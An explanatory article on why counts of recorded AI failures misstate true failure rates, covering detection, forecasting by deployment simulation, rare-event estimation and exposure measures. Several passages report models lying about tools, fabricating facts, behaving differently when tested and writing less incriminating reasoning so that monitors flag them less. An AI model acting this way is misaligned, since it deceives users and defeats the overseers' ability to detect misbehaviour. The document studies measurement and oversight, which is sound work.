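# Observed deployment failures as imperfect evidence of AI tail risk

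## Why a count of recorded failures is not the failure rate

Before releasing a new AI model, developers try to estimate how often it will fail in ways that matter, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice or claiming to have run a search that it never ran. This pre-release estimate is usually a rate, such as 2 failures in every 100,000 conversations. After the release, the developer counts the failures that come to light. Outsiders also keep records, such as the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection of harmful events involving AI systems of every kind, drawn mostly from the news. Comparing the estimate with the count is an obvious way to check the estimate and to decide whether the system is safe enough to leave running. The comparison is hardest for tail risk, the risk from failures that are very rare and very harmful, because the record may hold only a handful of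 cases or none.

There are good reasons to trust a failure rate observed in deployment more than one estimated before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe three weaknesses of ordinary pre-release tests: they may cover too few uses, evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Real use avoids the first two problems and mostly avoids the third. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list measurement of the prevalence of emerging risks among the gaps in the evidence, and consider wider access to data on real use relevant to judging safeguards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats the observed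 rate as the right answer when it tests the company's own forecasting method partly by whether its estimates came close to the rates "later observed in deployment".

But an observed rate is also a measurement. Williams and colleagues, who describe the technical details of the same OpenAI method, caution that every rate they report comes from a fixed measuring procedure that "may be imperfect". They use the same procedure before and after release, so an error common to both measurements tends to cancel in the comparison. If a grader (a language model or other classifier that labels outputs as failures or not) misses four in ten real failures both times, both rates are too low by the same proportion. The error remains when someone reads the post-release rate as a measure of how often users actually encountered failures.

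### From failures to a recorded count

The true failure rate is the number of failures that occur per unit of use, whether or not anyone records them. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred: conversations for a chatbot, miles for a self-driving car. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Detection probability is the chance that a failure which occurs ends up in the record. The recorded count is the number of failures that someone has found, confirmed and entered by a given date. On average,

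recorded count = exposure × true failure rate × detection probability,

or *E*[*C*] = *N* × *r* × *d* for short.

This holds when someone has checked every entry in the record. If a developer instead counts a grader's unchecked flags, the harmless outputs it wrongly flags add a second term, *N* × (1 − *r*) × *f*, where *f* is the false positive rate. When failures are rare, the second term can be as large as the first. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 will produce about 1,000 false entries for every 100 million conversations it reads.

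The statistics behind the relation come from fields with longer experience of incomplete registers. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) applies a two-step model to tuberculosis in Brazil, where doctors must notify the authorities of every case but the register still misses some. In the first step, the true number of cases in a given place and year follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with mean λ. In the second, each case has a probability π of reaching the register. The recorded count then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean π × λ, and the number of missed cases follows one with mean (1 − π) × λ. For an AI system, λ is exposure times the true failure rate, and π is the probability that a failure is detected.

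The distribution of recorded counts depends on λ and π only through their product, so doubling λ and halving π leaves the probability of every possible count unchanged. The register alone therefore cannot distinguish a common disease with poor detection from a rarer one with good detection. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the product more precise. Waiting for late reports does not resolve this ambiguity either. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner and Economou, 2019) points out that the total may still fall well short of the true count even after all delayed reports arrive.

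Separating the failure rate from the probability that a failure is recorded requires information from outside the count. Stoner and colleagues discuss two sources of such information, which are a subset of the data with complete recording and prior knowledge of the average detection probability. They had prior knowledge for Brazil because the World Health Organization had estimated that the country detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its tuberculosis cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. The developer of a new AI system usually starts without such an estimate.

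### A hypothetical assistant

A hypothetical AI assistant has 100 million conversations in a month. Its developer forecast 2 failures per 100,000 conversations, or 2,000 in the month. The true rate is 3 per 100,000, so 3,000 failures occur, but nobody at the company knows that number.

Of the 3,000 failures, 900 happen in conversations that the developer isn't allowed to read. The other 2,100 are in logs that it is allowed to review, and its grader and reviewers eventually flag and confirm 1,260 of them. Because confirmation and data entry take time, only 882 are in the record by the end of the month.

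| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Failures | Apparent rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that occur | | 3,000 | 3.00 |
| In logs that the developer may review | 70% | 2,100 | 2.10 |
| Flagged and confirmed | 60% | 1,260 | 1.26 |
| Recorded by month's end | 70% | 882 | 0.88 |

The detection probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 29.4%. Each share refers to the failures left over from the stage before, so the multiplication does not require the stages to be independent. Dividing the 882 recorded failures by 100 million gives 0.88 failures per 100,000, less than half the developer's forecast. This makes the assistant seem safer than predicted, although its actual failure rate is 1.5 times the forecast.

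The usual error bar reflects only chance variation in the count. For a Poisson count of 882, a 95% interval runs from roughly 824 to 940, or 0.82 to 0.94 per 100,000, which excludes both the forecast and the true rate. With hundreds of cases, chance variation is small compared with the uncertainty about detection.

Below are some of the true rates that fit the same 882 entries.

| Assumed detection probability | Implied true rate per 100,000 | Compared with the forecast of 2 |
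|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 | less than half |
| 60% | 1.47 | about a quarter lower |
| 42% | 2.10 | slightly higher |
| 29.4% | 3.00 | 1.5 times higher |
| 10% | 8.82 | 4.4 times higher |

The middle rows show the estimates from partial corrections. An analyst who allows only for the grader's misses divides by 60% and still concludes that the assistant beat its forecast. Allowing for the unreadable logs as well raises the estimate to 2.10, which makes the forecast look almost perfect. The analyst gets the true figure only by also allowing for late entries. But a developer can judge the forecast without knowing the detection probability exactly. The assistant is doing worse than forecast if that probability is below 44.1%, and better if it is above, because the 882 recorded failures are 44.1% of the 2,000 forecast.

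Comparisons between months have the same problem. Suppose the developer improves its grader, so that the next month it flags and confirms 80% of the failures in reviewable logs instead of 60%. The recorded count rises by a third, to 1,176, even though the assistant hasn't changed. If instead the number of conversations doubles and nothing else changes, the count doubles to 1,764, even though each conversation is as risky as before.

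Users send the developer only 30 reports about the 3,000 failures, which would imply a rate of 0.03 per 100,000. Such reports can still help show that a problem exists. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's checks before the update had not identified the problem. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release. The complaints did not show how many conversations had gone wrong. Dai and colleagues want developers and regulators to gather such reports systematically, but they accept that social media posts cannot establish how common a problem is in absolute terms, especially without data on actual use.

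### Counts from real deployments

For most AI systems, nobody outside the developer can check the recorded failures against a more complete record. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to disclose each year how many miles their cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database held at most four incidents for any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

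The media-based record and the state's collision counts differed in size, and they also barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.20. This may partly be noise, since counts between zero and four vary a good deal by chance, and it is partly because the state counts minor scrapes that are rarely news. Even so, the result suggests that a news-based record's detection probability changes from month to month, so scaling the record up by a single factor would not correct it. The database recorded no incidents in 54% of the months. Abraham and colleagues call such months "absence of evidence" and warn against taking them as evidence that no harm occurred.

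Mengesha and colleagues found a much wider gap. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with people in the United States about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024. The researchers estimated about 2.4 million such conversations that year, using OpenAI's published figures on its users and models and assumptions to extend them to other companies' chatbots. The estimate is rough, but the database could never have come close to it because news outlets report deaths and lawsuits, while an ordinary bad reply in a private chat reaches no journalist. The researchers therefore use database counts only as a lower bound.

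Their estimates for the following year show why exposure needs to be measured separately. In 2025, the number of bad conversations rose by two thirds to about 4 million, while the total number of conversations about self-harm tripled from about 4 million to about 12 million. If those figures are roughly right, the failure rate fell from about 60% to about 33% even though the number of failures rose. Someone who followed only the number of failures would wrongly conclude that talking to chatbots about self-harm had become more dangerous.

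### The comparison with drug safety

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects after approval, is the field with the longest experience of such counts. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from companies, health workers and patients, and since March 2026 it has kept them in a database called the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Many cases never reach it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for side effects, and in the median study 94% of the reactions found had gone unreported. The denominator is uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly how many people took a drug or for how long. FDA's 2005 *Guidance for Industry* still advises companies to divide reports by estimated use as one step in an investigation, but says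 the resulting figures "can by no means be considered incidence rates". The current database's public page also warns that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often side effects occur. The 2005 guidance adds that a drug may be causing an illness even if its reporting rate is below the illness's normal background rate. The hypothetical assistant's reassuring 0.88 is a similar case.

One weakness in comparing AI with medicines is that a medicine keeps its formula for years, whereas a developer may change an AI system several times in a month. A monthly count can therefore mix the failures of several different systems. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical variation within the life of one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions, among other adjustments,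 may explain some of the variation within a model's life.

The other difference favours AI. A drug regulator mostly learns of a side effect when somebody chooses to report it, but an AI developer may hold a complete log of what its system wrote and can search it for failures that no user mentioned. Such a search may still not cover every conversation. Williams and colleagues had to leave out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Outside researchers normally can't search a company's private logs at all, so they have to work from news stories, user reports and whatever the developer publishes. This puts them in much the same position as people who study drug reports.

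## What pre-release estimates predict and how they compare with recorded rates

The hypothetical assistant's developer expected 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. The most direct way to get such an estimate is to replay a large sample of past conversations with the new model and count the failures in its replies. This only works for failures common enough to appear in the sample. For rarer ones, researchers either extrapolate from the test questions most likely to cause a failure, or sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and use the results to calculate the original model's failure rate. OpenAI has compared the replay method's forecasts with rates recorded in real use. The researchers behind the other two methods checked them against larger test runs instead.

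### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI calls its version of the method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
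3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

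The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026, after excluding several kinds of traffic. Graders built on GPT-5 checked the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are per 100,000 replies, not per 100,000 conversations. They looked for 20 kinds of failure. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were deceptions, such as inventing the results of a search.

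The simulated conversations looked like real ones, at least to another model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score divides the larger of the forecast and the recorded rate by the smaller. Williams and colleagues call it the symmetric multiplicative error. A forecast of 2 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the recorded rate is 1 or 4. For the hypothetical assistant, the error is 2.3 against the recorded rate of 0.88 and 1.5 against the true rate of 3.

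A ratio is useless if one of the rates is zero. The researchers therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which turns *K* failures in *N* replies into a rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). Zero failures in 200,000 replies then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. With so few failures, chance matters a great deal, because a single failure in the same sample would triple the smoothed rate.

For their formal tests, the researchers used the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded count would be if the forecast were correct. The loss per reply for a forecast rate *p* is

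−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. Suppose the graders find 30 failures in a million replies. That count is about nine times as probable if the rate is 3 per 100,000 as if it is 2, so a forecast of 3 gets the lower loss. The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate.

Common failures dominate this score when it is averaged across categories, which is a drawback for assessing tail risk. The penalty for forecasting half the recorded rate is about 100 times as large for a failure with 300 recorded cases as for one with 3, however harmful the rarer failure is.

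### Forecasts against recorded rates

Across three releases and 20 kinds of failure, the forecasts were generally within 2 to 5 times the recorded rate. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and recorded rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but probably partly because some failures are far more common than others in every model. Changes from one model to the next are harder to predict.

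The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of forbidden content. In the 13 cases where a recorded rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the older tests 7 times (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, including those without an older test, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of the large changes.

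The 92% is somewhat less impressive given the details Williams and colleagues report. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, where those tests found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times.

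A developer could instead assume that the new model will fail as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than this simple rule in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (*p* = 0.66). The simple rule was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. The simulation had the lower loss in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know before release which rates will change by that much, so they can't choose to use the simulation only for those categories.

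The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, recorded | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very well, even though the recorded rate more than tripled. Its worst result was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The recorded rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far the method can be relied on in its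 current form. Fabricated facts lowered the forecast's score even more, although the error there was only a factor of 2.5, because the log-likelihood gives more weight to common failures.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the recorded rates. The revised forecasts were more accurate than estimates derived from the Challenging Prompts in 8 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.006). The team later found a mistake that had made the older tests look worse than they were, and correcting it reduced the advantage to 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not count this result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

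### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Any gap between this simulation and the recorded rate comes from the environment, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. Comparing this simulation with the original forecast, which used conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, shows the effect of changed conversations.

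The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was their use of different software to generate the simulated replies, which they have since fixed. These results are encouraging, but they come from a few similar releases of one chatbot. The researchers warn that the method may not work if a new model suddenly gained quite different abilities, because users would then start different conversations.

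Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing, and running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model imitate the responses of those systems. A second model then tried to pick the real task record out of a pair. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time and other aids. Both the imitator and the judge used GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws.

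OpenAI has since used the method before releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy, and warned of "significant biases" in some of its estimates. The forecast covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the product because other safeguards catch some bad replies. Such a forecast can be fairly compared with a deployment count only if both include the same safeguards.

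Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using the WildChat simulations, they could also identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

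*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations predate that behaviour. It did much worse on the six kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. The paper reports errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other two, which is hard to reconcile with its average error of 3.6 across all eight. A separate log-likelihood comparison also found the agentic forecasts worse, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and include little tool use.

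### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Methods for estimating rarer failures rely on the partial randomness of language models' output. A model may refuse the same dangerous request thousands of times and then comply once. Each request therefore has its own failure probability, and the failure rate in deployment is the average of these probabilities over the requests users make.

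Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the questions with the highest probabilities. They convert each question's failure probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that among the highest scores

ln(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where 1/*n* is the share of questions that score above ψ. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set. Extending it gives the score that only one question in, say, 100,000 would exceed, and converting that score back gives a forecast of the worst question's failure probability in a deployment of 100,000 questions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work, compares this to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from readings near the surface. The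 comparison also suggests how the method could fail, since some lakes turn abruptly colder below a certain depth.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions, written by a Claude model, about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *pᵢ* is the chance that question *i* produces a failure. With 1,000 test questions, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also drew the test and deployment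 questions from the same source, so the method may do worse when real users ask different questions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), offers a way to measure the probability for each question with less computation. The researchers compute the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add it to the model's activity as it writes. This produces an unsafe version that fails often. Using a technique called importance sampling, they sample this version's answers and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates the original model's failure probability.

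For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

The unsafe version still has to resemble the original. If it rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often, that answer will have an enormous weight when it appears, and the estimate will rise sharply. The researchers reduce this problem by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching to the original model partway through an answer. With these adjustments, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from direct sampling.

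Their results also show that judging a model by a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when the researchers took its single most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Paraphrasing one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised the estimated failure probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer can therefore infer little about a deployment from an accurate probability for one wording without also knowing how users phrase their requests.

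The method requires access to the model's internals and examples of the failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, remove the need for examples by training the unsafe version directly, and have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They worked with small models and with events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as particular words appearing, so they have not yet shown the same accuracy for real harms.

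Scoring is also more difficult at these probabilities, because an estimator may find nothing and return zero, which makes some common scores infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper's estimator usually beat the strongest alternative when both errors were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the alternative, even though it is less accurate.

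### When both measurements use the same graders

Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to simulated and real replies, so close agreement between predicted and recorded rates shows only that the forecast carries over to real use, not that the graders catch the failures that matter.

The hypothetical assistant's true failure rate is 3 per 100,000, but its grader catches only 60% of failures. A perfect simulation and a grading of every real conversation would therefore both give 1.8 per 100,000. The multiplicative error would be 1, the best possible score, even though the true rate is higher. Even a grader that missed every dangerous failure and flagged only trivial ones could produce a perfect match between the forecast and the recorded rate.

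The researchers acknowledge this dependence: "Accurate measurements of model misbehavior require accurate graders." They reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its published safety reports. They also note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

If a new model deceives users as often as the old one but reveals less in its reasoning, the graders will flag fewer replies both in the simulation and after release. The simulation would then correctly predict a fall in the recorded rate even though the model's behaviour had not improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI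 also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which could explain part of the drop. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but the drop in flags alone cannot show how much its behaviour improved.

Graders may also miss kinds of failure that nobody has described to them. Williams and colleagues reported no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations above a rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes their automated search finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Their main evidence for the search's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour in GPT-5.1.

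OpenAI tested a related weakness in its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of one known kind of misbehaviour at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least severity 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them severity 3, the level at which people normally review a case. A serious but unfamiliar failure could therefore leave some trace in the logs and never enter the confirmed count.

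A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, and worried that it might be "marking its own homework". Another OpenAI model ranked the 15 almost identically, which makes it less likely that the ranking reflects a quirk of one grader, but both graders could share a bias. A developer needs independent judgments of a random sample that includes replies the graders did not flag to find out how many failures they miss.

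## Defining a countable failure and measuring exposure

Two reviewers can reach the same count of failures only if they agree on what a failure is. An analyst who wants a rate must also decide which uses of the system belong in the denominator. It is safest to make both choices before counting, because someone who has already seen the incidents can pick a definition that makes the system look better or worse.

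Mengesha and colleagues propose writing the definition as a single question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For the hypothetical assistant, the question might be, "In a calendar month, in how many of the conversations where a user asks for health advice does the assistant recommend something dangerous?" Under this definition, repeating the same dangerous advice three times in one conversation counts as one failure. Other points need a written rule, such as whether the advice counts if the assistant also tells the user to check with a doctor.

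People disagree about which incidents count even when they work from the same written question. Mengesha and colleagues had three or four raters apply each of two such questions to entries in the AI Incident Database. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' average agreement on whether an entry matched was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for harms involving chatbots. With so few raters, these figures are rough, but they are low enough that a developer should have two people label the same sample before relying on either one's count.

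### The self-harm case study

The same researchers' study of bad chatbot replies to people seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm shows how much a count can depend on the definition. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one represented. The estimated total was 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

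Almost all of the increase came from two of the 12 matching entries for 2025. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Neither is a count of bad replies, because the first counts users who belong in the denominator and the second counts characters rather than conversations. Three more entries described safety tests, in which the testers were presumably not seeking support for themselves. Without the tests and the composite entries, six individual cases remain.

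A second news-based record, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite entries, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025. These counts are too small to reveal much about a trend. The researchers' search procedure requires them to abstain when either period has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

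The researchers therefore estimated the total separately. Their scheme ranks the evidence in four tiers. The best is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If none exists, the analyst combines partial sources. If those cannot support even a rough estimate, experts suggest a plausible range. The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

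For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement, so they combined partial sources:

1. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to all chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
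3. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations suggesting suicidal plans or intent. Summed over each year, this gave their totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations.
4. They multiplied these by the share of bad replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave the number of bad conversations in each year.

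The 0.15% is a share of people, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once. Each "conversation" in this estimate is therefore closer to a week in which a user had at least one such conversation. OpenAI measured the shares of bad replies in tests on challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones.

### Carrying a range for exposure into the rate

An estimate built this way needs a range. Mengesha and colleagues give each quantity an uncertainty factor *u*, which means that its 95% range runs from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. An exposure of 4 million with a factor of 1.5 could be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 6 million. They assume that the logarithm of each quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of (ln *u*)/1.96. If the errors in the failure count and in the exposure are independent,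 the factor for the rate follows from

(ln *u*ᵣₐₜₑ)² = (ln *u*_failures)² + (ln *u*_exposure)².

Suppose an outsider estimates the hypothetical assistant's 3,000 failures to within a factor of 1.5 and its 100 million conversations to within a factor of 2. The estimated rate is then 3 failures per 100,000 conversations to within a factor of about 2.2, or between 1.3 and 6.7. The developer's forecast of 2 is inside this range, so the outsider cannot tell whether the assistant did better or worse than forecast. Multiplying the two factors would give a range of 1 to 9, which is too wide because the two errors are unlikely to both be that large and push the rate in the same direction.

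For the self-harm question, the researchers assigned each year's harm an uncertainty factor of 2 and each year's exposure a factor of 1.5. The resulting 95% range for the change in harm per conversation runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 73%. After simulating many possible values, they gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", meaning that use grows while harm per use falls. They gave 9.8% to "escalating", meaning that harm per use rises and use does not fall, and the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

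The simulation probably overstates the uncertainty about whether the rate rose or fell. It draws harm and exposure independently, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. An error in a year's number of conversations therefore largely cancels when they divide harm by exposure. Whether the rate fell depends mainly on whether OpenAI's newer models really gave fewer bad replies and whether other companies' chatbots improved as much.

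In other cases the researchers abstained. They could not tell whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more breaches per attack. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but many records did not give the firm's size, and nobody had a usable count of attempted attacks. The researchers also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. The number of Americans online is known but barely changes from year to year, and the number whom scammers target is unknown.

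### Choosing the denominator

A denominator can be easy to measure and still be wrong for the question. The table compares some common choices.

| Denominator | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Comparing how often models give a bad reply | Some harms build up over thousands of messages |
| Conversations | Judging a whole exchange with a chatbot | Lengths vary enormously |
| Users | A person's risk over a month or year | Light and heavy users count equally |
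| Agent tasks | Comparing agents on similar work | A task may take a minute or several days |
| Hours | Agents that run for long periods | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Miles | Vehicles | Some roads are much more dangerous than others |

The choice of exposure unit can reverse a trend. Suppose the hypothetical assistant has 10 million users in both months. From the first month to the second, conversations rise from 100 million to 120 million, messages from 500 million to 750 million, and failures from 3,000 to 3,600. The failure rate rises 20% per user, stays the same per conversation, and falls 20% per message.

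| | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 users | 30 | 36 | up 20% |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 3.0 | 3.0 | none |
| Failures per 100,000 messages | 0.60 | 0.48 | down 20% |

All three rates are correct. In the second month, each message is less likely to produce a failure, but the average user is more likely to run into one because they use the assistant more. The developer's forecast was per conversation, so only the rate per conversation can test it.

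The best denominator is often the number of conversations in which the failure can happen. Suppose the assistant's 3,000 failures are all dangerous medical advice, and 5 million of its 100 million conversations are about health. The failure rate is 60 per 100,000 in health conversations, compared with 3 per 100,000 overall. If the number of health conversations doubles while total use stays the same, failures double to 6,000 and the overall rate rises to 6. An analyst who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the model had become worse, although its rate in health conversations is still 60. Millions of extra translation requests would lower the overall rate, and the analyst might then conclude that the model had become safer, even though its medical advice had not changed.

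The drawback of using the risky subset is that someone has to identify it. A classifier that missed half of the health conversations would double the apparent rate if reviewers still found all the failures. The overall rate is still useful for planning, for instance to predict how many failures a support team will have to handle.

### What usage figures exist

Most public discussion of AI incidents gives counts without a measure of use to divide them by. In TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. An editor of the database told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Use was also growing quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between January 2024 and January 2025. More than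 a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, so nobody could divide them by a particular product's use even if every company published its usage figures.

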